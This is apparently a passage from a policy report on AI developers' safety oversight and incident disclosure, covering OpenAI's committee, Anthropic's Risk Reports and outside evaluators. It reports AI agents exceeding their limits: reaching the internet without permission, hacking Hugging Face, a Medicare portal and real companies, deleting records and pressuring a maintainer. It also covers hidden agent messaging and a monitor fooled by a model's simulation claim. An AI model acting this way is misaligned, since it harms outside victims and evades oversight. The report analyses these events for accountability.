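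The committee's access to information is weaker. Its chair, Zico Kolter, may attend all meetings of the company's board and that board's committees, and he receives any safety and security information the board receives. If executives do not tell the board about a problem, this clause doesn't entitle him to hear about it, whereas an inspector general can demand an agency's records directly. The memorandum offers another route by requiring the company to give the foundation the staff and resources it reasonably needs, and the foundation's board makes the final decision on what is reasonable. But Not For Private Gain (2026), a group of advocates critical of the restructuring, had found no public evidence by September that the foundation had any staff dedicated to overseeing the company, and the committee's members are part-time directors.

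Kolter was also the only one of the foundation's ten directors who did not sit on the company's board, so any other director on the committee also helped govern the company that the committee oversees. The agreements required at least one more foundation-only director by late October 2026, but OpenAI had not yet named one in September.

In May 2026 Kolter testified in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, that the committee had twice formally requested a delay to a model. He said its requests for more data had delayed other models, and that nobody had pushed back. The public learned this from a trial transcript, and Not For Private Gain notes that the dates and reasons are still not public. The memorandum does not require the committee to announce a delay.

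The memorandum also gives the California Attorney General's office some rights to information. Senior people from the company must be available to meet the office every quarter, and members of another foundation committee must be available twice a year. OpenAI must supply "timely information about its operations" for those meetings. It must also publish an annual report on progress towards its mission and notify the Attorney General before it materially changes the Safety and Security Committee's authority. The foundation must give 21 days' notice before it consents to moving either headquarters out of California. No clause requires anyone to report a safety incident. An attorney general could reasonably argue that a serious break-in counts as "timely information", but the next quarterly meeting might be three months away.

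OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group, a panel of safety leaders from across the company, assesses models and safeguards and makes recommendations to management. Employees can also raise concerns under the company's published policy or through the anonymous channel that California requires of large developers. The company must share complaints from that channel with its directors at least quarterly, so Kolter should receive them too. None of these routes lets the group publish a finding that management wants to keep private.

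### The attack on Hugging Face

Most of what is known about OpenAI's side of the July attack comes from two documents the company published on 26 August, a technical report and the shorter *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). METR and Redwood Research, an independent AI research organisation, published their own analysis the same day.

| Date in 2026 | What happened | Who knew |
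|---|---|---|
| Around 26 May | An agent used an improvised message board and reached the internet without permission | An internal OpenAI team |
| 27 June | Security staff traced suspicious activity to a cybersecurity evaluation and let it continue | The staff on call |
| 5 July | OpenAI opened a security incident after an outage | Incident leaders, who did not know about the message board |
| 6 July | OpenAI reported a software flaw to JFrog, the software's maker | OpenAI and JFrog |
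| 11–13 July | Agents broke into Hugging Face's systems | Hugging Face within days, but not whose agents they were |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announced the attack | The public |
| 20 July | OpenAI connected the attack with its agents | OpenAI and Hugging Face |
| 21 July | OpenAI announced its involvement | The public |
| 5 August | OpenAI described the agents' message board at a security conference | The public |
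| 26 August | OpenAI, METR and Redwood Research published their reports | The public |

OpenAI had several warnings before the attack and did not act on them, as Axios reported in *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). By 27 June, on-call staff had worked out that agents were leaving one another messages on an internal server, but they advised that the evaluation did not need to stop. Eight days later, the leaders who dealt with an outage did not know about the message board. OpenAI resumed its cybersecurity evaluations on 7 July, four days before the break-in.

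OpenAI admits that it handled and escalated these early warnings poorly. It does not describe anyone who tried to escalate and met resistance. More likely, the people who saw the messages found them odd but not dangerous. A right to go over a manager's head does little for someone who sees nothing worth reporting. A fixed rule might have helped more, such as a duty to tell the Safety Advisory Group within a day whenever an agent reaches the internet without permission, because it would have applied even if nobody was alarmed.

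OpenAI says it is now writing rules of this kind. They will set out which behaviour staff must escalate, which teams must respond, who can stop a run or approve restarting it, and who coordinates notices to outsiders affected by an incident. The published outline does not specify when anyone must inform the Safety and Security Committee.

### Who decided to disclose the attack

Hugging Face published its notice before it knew which company's model was involved. It had also reported the attack to law enforcement, according to its *Security incident disclosure* (2026). OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day, as a customer worried about its own data.

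As Not For Private Gain stresses, OpenAI recognised its role only after Hugging Face had gone public. The two companies might have made the connection without the announcement, though perhaps not as quickly. OpenAI's own monitoring raised an alert on 19 July that at first seemed unrelated to Hugging Face. The next day, its responders found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored, and contacted the company. Hugging Face had already replaced two of those credentials after the attack, and had found the name of an OpenAI server in its own investigation.

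OpenAI's public announcement followed within a day and named no official who had approved it. It said that OpenAI's security team had discovered the activity internally, but did not mention that staff had seen signs of trouble in May and June. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI first disclosed the message board on 5 August. The account of missed warnings followed on 26 August. The public therefore learned what the agents had done five weeks before it learned what OpenAI's employees had noticed beforehand. Some of that delay is understandable, since investigators had to reconstruct months of activity. But OpenAI's own responders had made the 27 June decision only recently, and it was the part of the story most embarrassing to the company.

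OpenAI had asked METR and Redwood Research to examine only 7 to 13 July. The earlier warnings fell outside that period, so outsiders still depend on OpenAI for information about them.

A state official told legislators that the hack fell below the threshold for a report, which would mean California's 15-day deadline did not apply. If it had applied from 20 July, OpenAI would have had until 4 August to tell the state.

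A member of the safety team who understood the danger in June could have gone to the state Attorney General, but would have struggled to meet the conditions in SB 53. Improvised messages on an internal server are not an obvious sign of catastrophe, and it was not clear that OpenAI had broken its own published safety framework. According to Not For Private Gain, the framework that OpenAI wrote in May 2026 to comply with SB 53 largely covers models used outside the company, while its older Preparedness Framework also covers models used internally. If so, an employee worried about an internal test would have had trouble identifying a breach.

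SB 53 also gave the employee no protection for warning Hugging Face directly. The attack ran for days after agents found Hugging Face credentials, so such a warning could have been more useful than a letter to a prosecutor.

It is less clear whether the Safety and Security Committee could have disclosed anything. The California memorandum neither gives the committee a right to publish nor forbids it to speak. The foundation board's written resolution of September 2024 defines the committee's authority in more detail, but Not For Private Gain was still asking OpenAI to release the resolution two years later.

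The published record also does not show when the committee first heard of the problem. On 21 July OpenAI (2026) said that it was "regularly briefing" the committee on new controls. In an update a week later, it said it would review the matter with the committee once its own investigation was complete. A version of the page that OpenAI (2026) later replaced described the investigation as having "oversight from the Safety and Security Committee". These statements are compatible, but none gives a date before 21 July. The committee could not have used its approval right to stop the evaluations from resuming if it knew nothing in June. If it did know, OpenAI and the foundation would have to explain why the evaluations resumed anyway.

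### Eighty-three days before Australia was told

The fullest account of the Medicare incident comes from almost 100 pages of government emails and text messages that an Australian minister released on 23 November, after a senator asked for them. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* goes through them day by day. OpenAI had asked an internal agent to research medical spending. Early on 19 June, Australian time, the agent got into the Medicare statistics portal and retrieved public and non-public data. OpenAI has said it found no evidence of access to patients' records or personal information.

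Neither side appears to have noticed at the time. After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI searched billions of past evaluation and training runs for similar behaviour, and by 12 August its security team had recorded the Medicare incident. OpenAI emailed Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare, at 2.42 am on 10 September, 83 days after the access. The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* (2026) dates the access to 18 June, which was the date in San Francisco at the time. Counting from that date to the Australian date of the email gives 84 days.

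OpenAI published its account of the Hugging Face attack on 26 August. Its security team had known about the portal for two weeks by then. Services Australia received the email 15 days after the account was published.

The email said that a model had found a way to make the server run commands without a password, read parts of internal files and created a small test file. OpenAI offered a briefing and supporting evidence. Services Australia's staff found the message the following afternoon during a daily check of the inbox. They confirmed the weakness on 15 September and took the portal offline that evening.

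At least 34 days had passed since OpenAI recorded the incident. The strongest argument against the delay is that anyone else who found the same weakness could have used it during that time. The agency could have closed the portal without knowing why the agent had misbehaved.

On 6 October, Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, told a parliamentary inquiry in Sydney that the company had wanted to understand more of the facts before it contacted the people affected, according to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*. KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks ‘not good enough’* reports that, when asked why the company had not gone directly to ministers, he said staff had seen a technical problem and looked for "technical counterparties". He accepted that neither explanation excused the company and that its response was "not good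 enough".

OpenAI treated the two victims very differently, and the wish to understand the facts first doesn't explain why. On 20 July, when its investigation had barely begun, it told Hugging Face what it suspected. But Hugging Face had already announced the attack, reported it to law enforcement and found traces of OpenAI in its own records, so silence would have been risky for OpenAI as well as wrong. In the Australian case, nobody outside OpenAI seems to have known about the breach before the company sent its email. Kwon agreed at the hearing that the breach "might not have been discovered" without that email.

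The attack on Hugging Face was also far more serious than the Medicare incident, which Services Australia first rated "low" in impact. OpenAI was working through a huge backlog, and by October it had told more than 100 organisations about incidents involving its agents. Some sorting by severity was sensible, but a short email about an open weakness in a government website takes little time to write, and having so many organisations to notify gave OpenAI more reason to use a standard message.

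### Who could have told the Australian government sooner

OpenAI regarded the notice as voluntary. Kwon said the company had been trying to develop "a standard to apply to our voluntary actions" and would support mandatory disclosure because it would set clear expectations. In October, Australia was still considering a compulsory reporting scheme for AI-related cybersecurity incidents. A briefing for the minister on 18 September had described the breach as having no regulatory implications, but the government later began examining whether the breach had broken Australian law. California's reporting rule would have been little help because, on the published facts, the incident hurt nobody and caused no major damage.

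An OpenAI security engineer who disliked the wait would have had no obvious legally protected way to warn Services Australia. California's AI law names only American authorities, and the state's general whistleblower law may not cover reports to a foreign government. If the legal conditions were met, the engineer could have told the California Attorney General and hoped that the office would alert the Australian government.

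The released papers come from the Australian side, so they cannot show who at OpenAI chose the public inbox, who knew about the portal between 12 August and 10 September, or whether the Safety and Security Committee had heard about it. Senior people from OpenAI were supposed to be available to the California Attorney General every quarter, so they may have had a chance to raise the matter in those 83 days. Not For Private Gain found no public information about how often such meetings took place or what was said at them.

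The news also spread slowly within the Australian government. The agency's head of cybersecurity briefed the minister's advisers on 17 September. The Prime Minister's office and the country's AI Safety Institute heard two days later, nine days after OpenAI's email. When an adviser asked whether the institute had been involved, the cybersecurity chief replied that checking and fixing the problem had come first. That order was defensible, but an institute set up to study AI risks might have noticed sooner that the agent, rather than the weakness in the portal, was the unusual part.

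Some Australian officials cared as much about controlling publicity as about learning the facts. On 18 September a member of the minister's staff noticed press reports about six other incidents that OpenAI had disclosed overseas. According to those reports, OpenAI would publish incidents within six business days if they were "ready for disclosure", and within 12 if they needed a minor investigation. The cybersecurity chief then said he would ask OpenAI not to publish anything about Medicare without "mutual agreement".

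He had some reason to want time, because publicity can attract attackers before engineers have repaired a system. But the portal had already been offline for three days, which reduced that danger. His request also shows why notifying the victim does not always substitute for notifying the public, since an agency that has just learned that its security is weak may be happy for the developer to keep quiet.

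OpenAI's timetable was better than none, but the company decided when an incident was "ready" and could change the timetable at any time. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese made the breaches public in late September, more than three months after the access.

Kwon promised that OpenAI would now notify affected organisations at once, even with incomplete information. There is some evidence that it has started to do so. He told the inquiry that the week before, the company had alerted the New South Wales government to another hack within 48 hours. OpenAI was also reviewing its agents' tests back to November 2025, so it may have older incidents to report. Australia has since set up a taskforce and a rapid review, and plans AI safety legislation for 2027.

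### The shelved release of GPT-6.1 Astra

The public learned from a Wall Street Journal report on 28 September, relayed by Reuters, that OpenAI had shelved the public release of GPT-6.1 Astra planned for October. In internal tests, the model had not reliably stayed within the limits of its authorisation. This was important news for anyone who had followed the Hugging Face attack.

California's disclosure rules work badly when a company finds a problem and holds a model back. The public report is triggered by a release, so the company doesn't have to publish one, and the state keeps any summary of the risks from internal use confidential. The memorandum with the California Attorney General has no specific rule for a cancelled release either. If the Safety and Security Committee had ordered the cancellation, which is its greatest power, it would not have had to tell anyone outside OpenAI.

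California's AI law would not protect an employee who gave such findings to a reporter. Requiring companies to announce every shelved model would close this gap, but it could also discourage caution. If postponing a model means publishing its faults, executives have a reason to release it with extra safeguards instead, or to stop testing before they find something that would justify a delay.

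## Anthropic's risk reports and the outside evaluators' right to publish

OpenAI did not have to tell the public why it shelved GPT-6.1 Astra. Anthropic has promised to publish that sort of information on a schedule as part of its Responsible Scaling Policy, a voluntary framework for managing catastrophic risks. Its Risk Report of 14 August 2026 described "Model 2", an internal model that appears to be more powerful than its best released models and that it does not plan to release, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026). Outside evaluators have checked several of the company's reports, and the value of those checks depends on what the evaluators may publish without Anthropic's consent.

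### What a Risk Report must contain

Anthropic rewrote its *Responsible Scaling Policy* in February 2026 and had amended it four times by July. Version 3.4 (2026), which took effect on 8 July, requires a Risk Report every three to six months. Each report describes the company's position as of a "coverage date" no more than 30 days before publication. It must cover every model that the public can use on that date, and any internal model that Anthropic has decided could pose significantly greater risks than earlier ones, either by acting against its developer's intentions in a high-stakes setting or by automating research. Any model that Anthropic uses for large-scale, fully autonomous research must be covered even without such a decision.

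Anthropic's risk report must set out the catastrophic risks the company considered, the test results for each model and the safeguards in force. It must estimate the risk that remains and explain whether the benefits justify it. It must also cover what has happened since the last report, including changes to safeguards, new models the company started using internally and any safety goals it missed. Reporting these changes and missed goals makes it harder for Anthropic to drop a promise quietly, much as an inspector general's list of unfinished recommendations does for an agency.

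Between reports, Anthropic must publish a new risk analysis only if it releases a significantly more capable model or finds that an internal model could pose significantly greater risks than those it has already analysed in public. Such a finding starts a 30-day deadline. Both cases concern new models, so Anthropic can leave an accident involving an old model until the next report.

### Who approves the report and who can read all of it

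Anthropic's experts draft the risk report and collect criticism from colleagues. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of carrying out the policy, then approve it. They must promptly send their decision, the report and the internal criticism to the board and to the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body of outside trustees that elects some of Anthropic's directors. This is a fairly good transmission duty because executives cannot give the directors the conclusion without the objections to it.

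The board and the Trust normally receive the report after the executives approve it. Board and Trust approval is needed only if Anthropic's case for going ahead relies heavily on "marginal risk", the argument that its models add little to the danger other companies' models already create.

| Reader | What the policy promises |
|---|---|
| Board and Trust | The report, the executives' decision and the internal criticism |
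| At least 200 employees | The full text |
| All staff with regular clearance | A version with minimal redactions |
| An outside reviewer in a full external review | A version with only the redactions the law requires or Anthropic needs to keep its legal rights |
| The public | A redacted version that discloses each redaction |

Anthropic may redact the public version for reasons that include legal obligations, intellectual property, public safety and personal privacy. It must disclose that each redaction exists and aims to justify it briefly, but the disclosure can contain very little detail. The contents page of Anthropic's Risk Report for February 2026 lists one item only as "[Appendix redacted]". In another risk document, Anthropic said that it removed commercially sensitive text where the public benefit did not justify revealing it, so the company weighs its own commercial interest against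 the public's interest in reading the text.

Until July, Anthropic promised the full text of its risk reports to all staff with regular clearance. It cut this to "at least 200" employees because the company was growing and some information was too sensitive to share so widely. The change is reasonable as a security measure, but the policy relies on employees who have read the full text to object if the public version is misleading, and fewer can now do so. In the federal contract-audit scheme, congressional committees outside the agency compare the full and public versions.

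### When Anthropic must get an outside review

The policy requires a full external review only if a report covers a "highly capable" model and is "significantly redacted". A report counts as significantly redacted if a reader of the public version could not meaningfully judge whether Anthropic's conclusions are right.

The chief executive, the Responsible Scaling Officer, the board or the Trust can each decide that a report meets the second condition. The first condition is much harder to meet. A model is highly capable if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if AI progress has accelerated dramatically, probably because of automated research. Anthropic defines dramatic acceleration as a doubling of the rate of progress. If a normal year's improvements in hardware and methods were worth a ninefold increase in computing power, a year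 at double the rate would bring two years' improvements, worth an 81-fold increase. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research organisation GovAI, calls this "a very high bar".

In July Anthropic clarified that the threshold is not met if AI tools merely offset a slowdown from other causes. This makes sense for detecting runaway progress, but it is a strange condition for outside review. Models could be doing most of a company's research, and the public report could leave out a great deal, without anyone outside having a right to check it.

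The Trust can bypass both conditions. Since 29 April 2026, it has been able to request an external review of any Risk Report, and it must approve Anthropic's choice of reviewer (Anthropic, 2026). The review may be public or private, so outsiders may not be able to read it. The Trust had not used this power on the August report. *Anthropic Risk Report* (thezvi, 2026), a commentary that was broadly positive about the report, says the trustees should at least use the power next time.

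Even a full review may come after Anthropic has acted on its decision. If the executives approve a report on 1 March and send it to the board and the Trust that day, the reviewer must receive it by 8 March, and Anthropic would ask the reviewer to comment publicly within 30 days, by 7 April. Anthropic says it will try to have reviews completed before the board and the Trust consider a report, but it has not committed to this.

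### How staff report a breach of the policy

Anthropic's employees can report a suspected breach of the policy, anonymously if they wish, to the Responsible Scaling Officer or to at least one executive who does not report to that officer. If the complaint is about the officer, at least one recipient must be a board member. The policy has no such rule for a complaint about the chief executive.

Anthropic promises to investigate an employee's complaint, record its findings and protect the employee from retaliation. The board receives quarterly updates on all such complaints, including unsubstantiated ones. If Anthropic substantiates a complaint and finds a material safety risk, it must tell the board promptly, and it "may" tell the public. The procedure gives the Trust no role. Anthropic must regularly brief the trustees on matters related to Risk Reports, but they would hear of a complaint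 only if someone chose to include it in a briefing.

The policy's flexibility also limits what counts as a breach. Suppose an engineer discovers in October that managers have switched off a monitoring system described in the August report. Anthropic has promised to keep its practices in line with its reports or to "track and report noteworthy changes and deviations", usually in the next report. An executive could reply that nobody has broken the policy because the next report will mention the change. The engineer might disagree, and since early 2026 staff have had an informal way to ask whether something is a violation. But the next report could be up to six months away, and the promise to report the change does little to restore monitoring in the meantime.

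Employees who speak publicly have some protection. Anthropic says it will not use non-disparagement agreements, which forbid criticism of the company, to discourage anyone from raising safety concerns. Anthropic does not mention confidentiality in this commitment. A former employee could therefore say that Anthropic's monitoring is weak, but might still break a contract by quoting a redacted passage as evidence.

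Anthropic has admitted breaches before. In October 2024 it disclosed that it had finished one set of evaluations three days late and that some tests had lacked basic techniques for drawing out a model's abilities. It judged the effect on safety to be minimal, and lengthened the interval between evaluations from three months to six. The board must approve such amendments in consultation with the Trust, and Anthropic must publish them by the day they take effect. But thezvi pointed out in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that a company is mainly asking for trust if it can change its commitments at any time.

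### The August 2026 Risk Report

The August report is 186 pages long and has a coverage date of 15 July. Its most serious disclosure, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026), concerned Anthropic's classifiers, the programs that block requests for help with biological weapons. From May 2025 to April 2026, these did not run on the platforms where contractors rate and test its models. About 50,000 people had access to the platforms and exchanged around 133 million messages with the models. The setting that disabled the blocking also disabled the logging, so Anthropic's normal review could not detect anything suspicious.

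Anthropic later used one of its models, Claude Sonnet 5, to search the contractors' side of these conversations. It flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk, of which 757 came from Anthropic's own teams and another 378 were deliberate tests of the safeguards. Staff read the remaining 62 and a random 30 of the tests, and found no clearly concerning misuse. This is somewhat reassuring, but people read only 92 transcripts, and the result depends on how well Sonnet 5 flagged risky ones.

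The company also corrected its February report, which had called the risk from its models "very low" without considering the contractor platforms. It now says that the risk at that time was "low", and that finding this gap makes it more likely that other, similar gaps exist. Few organisations would volunteer that admission. But the gap had closed in April, and the public did not learn of it until August. A reporting schedule of up to six months can delay disclosure in this way, as an inspector general's semiannual report can.

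Anthropic also raised its rating for high-stakes misalignment from "very low" to "low", citing recent incidents in cybersecurity evaluations. It thought its arguments probably still supported "very low" but wanted to allow for uncertainty.

Anthropic withheld at least two important things from the public version. One was a description of specific weaknesses in the system that monitors its AI agents. Anthropic did disclose that the system does not cover all use of agents, that there are simple ways to disable it, and that reviewers read about 50 suspicious agent runs a week. It kept the details in the full version only, to keep them out of search engines and training data. rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a post on a cybersecurity blog, called this decision reasonable but the gap notable. The case for secrecy is stronger here than for most withheld information, because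 a future model could learn from the published text how to avoid the monitor.

The other omission was an entire incident, and the public learned of its importance from an unusual review. Anthropic gave an instance of Mythos 5, one of its most capable models, access to internal documents, code and staff messages, and asked it whether the draft misrepresented, omitted or over-redacted anything. After a 24-minute review, the model described the draft as candid and largely faithful, but called one section "more reassuring than the full record supports". It also ranked the missing incident among the most informative about how the models behave and argued that Anthropic could have published a less specific account. Anthropic called the criticisms fair and published them, but left the incident out of the public report.

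This review cannot be treated as independent, because a model that Anthropic trained was judging Anthropic's assessment of its own models, a limit the text acknowledges. But the model had wider access to internal records than most outside reviewers get, and its review revealed that senior staff had disagreed about raising the risk rating.

The missing incident also exposes a weakness in the rule on outside review. If the incident really was so informative, a safety researcher might well consider it important to judging the overall risk, and the report could then count as significantly redacted. That still would not have triggered a review, because Anthropic did not consider any of its models "highly capable". It said that AI had made its research significantly faster, but less than twice as fast.

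### The disclosure of 30 July

Anthropic's disclosure of three break-ins by its own models tests how the policy works in an emergency. Anthropic published *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) nine days after OpenAI announced that its agents had attacked Hugging Face. Anthropic's models had been taking hacking tests built by an outside partner. The models were told in their instructions that they had no internet access, but a configuration error had left them connected.

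Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the public library from which most Python software is installed, and 15 real systems installed it. Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company whose name resembled its fictional target's, downloaded user data in bulk and deleted records. An internal research model broke into other organisations' accounts but stopped when it concluded that they were real.

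The earliest of these incidents happened in April and went unnoticed for about three months. Anthropic began checking its test records on 23 July, two days after OpenAI's announcement, according to a letter published by Rep. Casar's office (2026). It suspended its cybersecurity evaluations the same day and notified the affected organisations on 27 July. IntelliNews' *Anthropic says Claude AI models breached three companies during cyber tests* reports that two of the organisations had not detected anything and that Anthropic was still trying to reach the third when it went public.

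Once Anthropic started looking, it took no more than four days to start warning the victims, far less time than OpenAI took to warn the Australian government about the Medicare incident. But Anthropic should have looked sooner. It had the records of the April incident all along and searched them only after another company was embarrassed.

The Responsible Scaling Policy did not prompt any of this. It sets no deadline for telling victims or the public about an incident, and its rule on updates between reports applies only to new models. Cybersecurity is not one of the main threats that Risk Reports must cover. The staff reporting procedure may not have applied either, because a partner's configuration error does not necessarily breach the policy. The board and the Trust were entitled to updates, but not to urgent notice of an incident that no employee had reported. The policy did affect Anthropic's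 later reporting. Anthropic used the incidents to justify the higher risk rating in its August report, although it had discovered them after the coverage date and did not have to include them.

The incidents also weakened one of the report's arguments. Anthropic relied partly on its monitoring to argue that it would notice a seriously misaligned model. Thezvi replied that the company had not noticed unintended internet access in 141,006 test runs until it went back to look.

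### What the first account got wrong

In July, Anthropic described the incidents mainly as operational failures and said the models appeared to have believed they were in a simulation. In September, it withdrew that explanation. It now thinks the models interpreted the evidence in ways that justified continuing, and that they pursued their tasks recklessly (Anthropic, 2026).

Its researchers reran Mythos 5 from points in the original test, changing the evidence given to the model each time. Clearer evidence that the internet was real did not meaningfully change what the model did, and it stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Other copies of the model, when shown the same outputs one at a time without the earlier context, were much more likely to recognise that the system was real. The researchers also tested new monitors that read a model's written reasoning. These would have missed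 the Mythos 5 incident because they also treated the model's claim to be in a simulation as true.

Anthropic published the full transcript of the Mythos 5 incident so that others could check its analysis. It admitted that it should not have made such strong claims in July, and explained that it had wanted to disclose the incidents promptly. Prompt disclosure was the right priority, because the victims needed to know what had happened to their systems and could wait to learn why. But Anthropic could have published the facts in July without making claims about the models' beliefs.

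The September assessment added a fourth incident, in which an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 had attacked a real target in January. Anthropic's first search, of about 141,000 transcripts, had missed it. Staff found it in August while collecting transcripts for METR's planned investigation of the other three. The company then scanned 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as serious.

The discovery is good evidence that outside investigation is useful, even though METR had not yet reported anything. A team that has to hand over its records must first find out what records it has, while a team working only internally can decide that its search was thorough enough.

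### What METR may publish about Anthropic

METR's agreement on the four incidents gives it access to transcripts from outside the period when they occurred and lets Anthropic's employees share confidential information with it. The agreement runs for eight weeks, and the two sides can extend it. This access is broader than what METR and Redwood Research had in the Hugging Face case, where OpenAI asked them to examine a single week.

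Anthropic's summary of the agreement covers access and time but gives no terms for publishing the findings. In the letter from Casar's office, members of Congress asked Anthropic to commit to publishing METR's findings in full and to say by what date. They also complained that the company had been unwilling to provide information they had requested. A company's promise to cooperate with an evaluator does not give Congress a right to see the findings.

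For formal reviews of Risk Reports, Anthropic's policy requires it to ask the reviewer for a written report that is made public. The reviewer may not disclose confidential information, such as a model's architecture, cost or size, but is otherwise free to criticise both the Risk Report and Anthropic's conduct. The policy gives Anthropic no right to change the reviewer's conclusions or stop publication. It does not specify who decides whether a disputed fact is confidential, and a company could use that gap to delay or weaken a review.

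The reviewer must also judge the redactions' general scope, Anthropic's stated reasons for them, how they balance the company's interests against the public's, and whether any redacted passage matters to a point on which the reviewer disagrees with Anthropic. The last judgment is the most useful because it lets the reviewer tell readers that something important is missing without revealing what it is.

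METR had tried out much of this before the policy required it. In a 2025 pilot, Anthropic gave METR redacted and unredacted drafts of a report on whether Anthropic's models might sabotage the company's work. METR (2025) obtained further evidence in writing and in conversation, and found the redactions justified on balance. Both the report and METR's review went through several revisions during the exchange.

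In 2026 METR reviewed a similar report on Claude Opus 4.6. The first edition of METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) covered the version of 11 February, and a later edition covered a version that Anthropic shared on 3 March. Anthropic gave METR the unredacted text and other materials. In the later edition, METR found the evidence generally clear but thought more analysis would have helped in some places.

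METR was more critical of the February Risk Report. It reviewed one section, on the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models automating research. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026) found that Anthropic had not adequately supported its conclusion. The conclusion may still have been right, but a company would prefer that its reviewer not publish a finding that its argument is inadequate.

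That review appeared on 8 May, more than two months after the report. By then METR expected Anthropic to revise the public text, so METR (2026) published its original review alongside an updated one, with an appendix on the differences, and promised another update if Anthropic's final changes affected its opinions. Publishing both versions is a good approach because it lets the developer improve its report while keeping the original criticism on record. If the reviewer published only a milder final version after the developer made corrections, readers would never learn how weak the developer's original argument was.

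METR examined only the section on automated research, so its review did not cover the contractor platforms that had no bioweapon filters. Reading the whole unredacted report would not have exposed that problem either, because Anthropic had not considered those platforms when it wrote the report.

### Evaluations that start from the evaluator's own question

In most of these reviews, METR judged an argument that Anthropic had made. For its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), METR instead started from its own question, whether AI agents working inside a developer might act against that developer. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part, giving METR access to non-public information and to their most capable internal models, including the models' raw written reasoning.

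METR wrote a private report for each company. The companies could then choose which of their non-public evidence to let METR use in the public report, but they "had no editorial control", according to METR's summary, reproduced in Backlist's *METR’s first Frontier Risk Report*. METR also said that, except where the report noted otherwise, no redacted information was important to its conclusions.

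That statement makes the companies' power over evidence less worrying. A developer that cannot change a conclusion can still make it look weak by withholding the facts behind it, but readers who trust METR at least know from its report whether this has happened. They have some reason to trust METR, because the report's findings were not flattering. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) summarises one finding, that the agents plausibly had the ability and motive to start a small "rogue deployment", in which they would run without human knowledge.

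The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, has also published unwelcome news about an Anthropic model. On 4 August 2026 it disclosed that agents running on Mythos 5 had targeted real people and organisations during one of its cybersecurity tests. According to an earlier letter from Rep. Casar's office (2026), one agent tried to insert malicious code into an open-source project and created false online profiles to pressure the person in charge of it. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) notes that the model had internet access this time because the institute had deliberately provided it. A developer would have found it hard to object to publication, since the people affected were outsiders and the institute was admitting its own part.

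### Whether review by the developer compromises independence

Critics of these arrangements can point to influence that doesn't show in the published text. The developer often chooses the evaluator and the question, and can decline to work with that evaluator again. Anthropic's policy rules out reviewers who have a financial interest in the company and teams that would have no income or standing without continued work from AI developers. The second test is weak, because an evaluator with other income may still need access to the leading models to do work that anyone will read. Rif Saurous of METR has described the "soft pressure" on auditors to stay on good terms with developers.

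While access is voluntary, developers would very likely refuse to grant it without some control over their secrets. No company would show outsiders its unreleased models if those outsiders could publish the architecture or explain how to evade the company's monitoring. An evaluator that refused every restriction would be independent, but it could test only the products available to the public and would never see evidence like the five passages missing from the public version of the February report.

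But this reply justifies less control than developers sometimes want. It supports a right to check a draft for confidential facts, but not to soften its conclusions, delay a report indefinitely or limit an investigation to the week when the company looks most careful. METR's work in 2026 suggests that developers can be persuaded to accept this distinction, since four of them provided access to their models even though they had given up editorial control. Outsiders cannot count the investigations that developers refused to allow or the statements that evaluators chose to leave out.

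Anthropic and OpenAI both pledged in September 2026 to admit embedded evaluators, outsiders who would work inside the companies. They could see a problem as it develops, without waiting for a finished report. They would also learn far more that a company could call confidential, so a veto over confidential facts would cover more of what they knew. The right to say publicly that a redaction is material would therefore matter more to them than to an occasional reviewer. An embedded evaluator who had read about the incident missing from the August report could have told the public whether it changed the overall picture, without describing the incident.

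## Disclosure rights proposed for AI safety staff

Safety researchers employed by an AI developer have usually signed a confidentiality agreement long before they find anything worth disclosing, whereas outside evaluators can agree on what they may publish before starting work and turn the work down if the terms are bad. Proposals to give employees more freedom to disclose differ mainly in whether they could tell the company's board, the government or the public. So far, developers have conceded the most on disclosure to the board and the least on disclosure to the public.

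### Reports to the board

Jonas Schuett (2023), in *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function*, argues that each developer should have a team that reports to the board instead of to executives and checks how well the company manages risk. He builds on the Three Lines Model, which most listed companies use. The first line makes and sells the products and bears the main responsibility for their risks. The second line, where an AI safety team would usually belong, provides expert help to the first and challenges its decisions. The third line, internal audit, takes no part in running the business and tells the board whether the other two are doing their jobs.

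Boards need internal auditors because most outside directors work part-time and learn about risks from executives, who may tell them what they want to hear. If a chief risk officer reports that a new model poses little danger, for example, the head of internal audit could tell the board that the method behind the estimate is flawed. Schuett also wants auditors to attend meetings, interview staff and read documents to check whether the company is following its published safety framework. Pausing development would be so expensive that the people who assess the safeguards have a strong incentive to find them adequate.

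Internal audit could also be a contact point for whistleblowers. In Schuett's example, an engineer thinks a model shows early signs of seeking power, but the research lead wants to release it and threatens to fire the engineer for speaking up. The auditors could take the case to the board without revealing any secrets outside the company. This would help the engineer but give the safety team no right of its own, because the auditors would decide what to pass on.

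Schuett admits that executives often find informal ways to influence internal auditors, and that few people know both AI and auditing. Audits could also delay a release by weeks or months. He thinks such a delay might be in a developer's interest, since Alphabet lost $100 billion in market value after Google's chatbot Bard made mistakes in a public demonstration. The studies he cites link internal audit with stronger controls and better fraud prevention in other industries, but that may be because well-run companies are more likely to have good auditors. The later paper *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* covers practical choices, such as how to staff the audits. Outsiders would be more independent of management, but hiring them would expose the company's secrets to more people.

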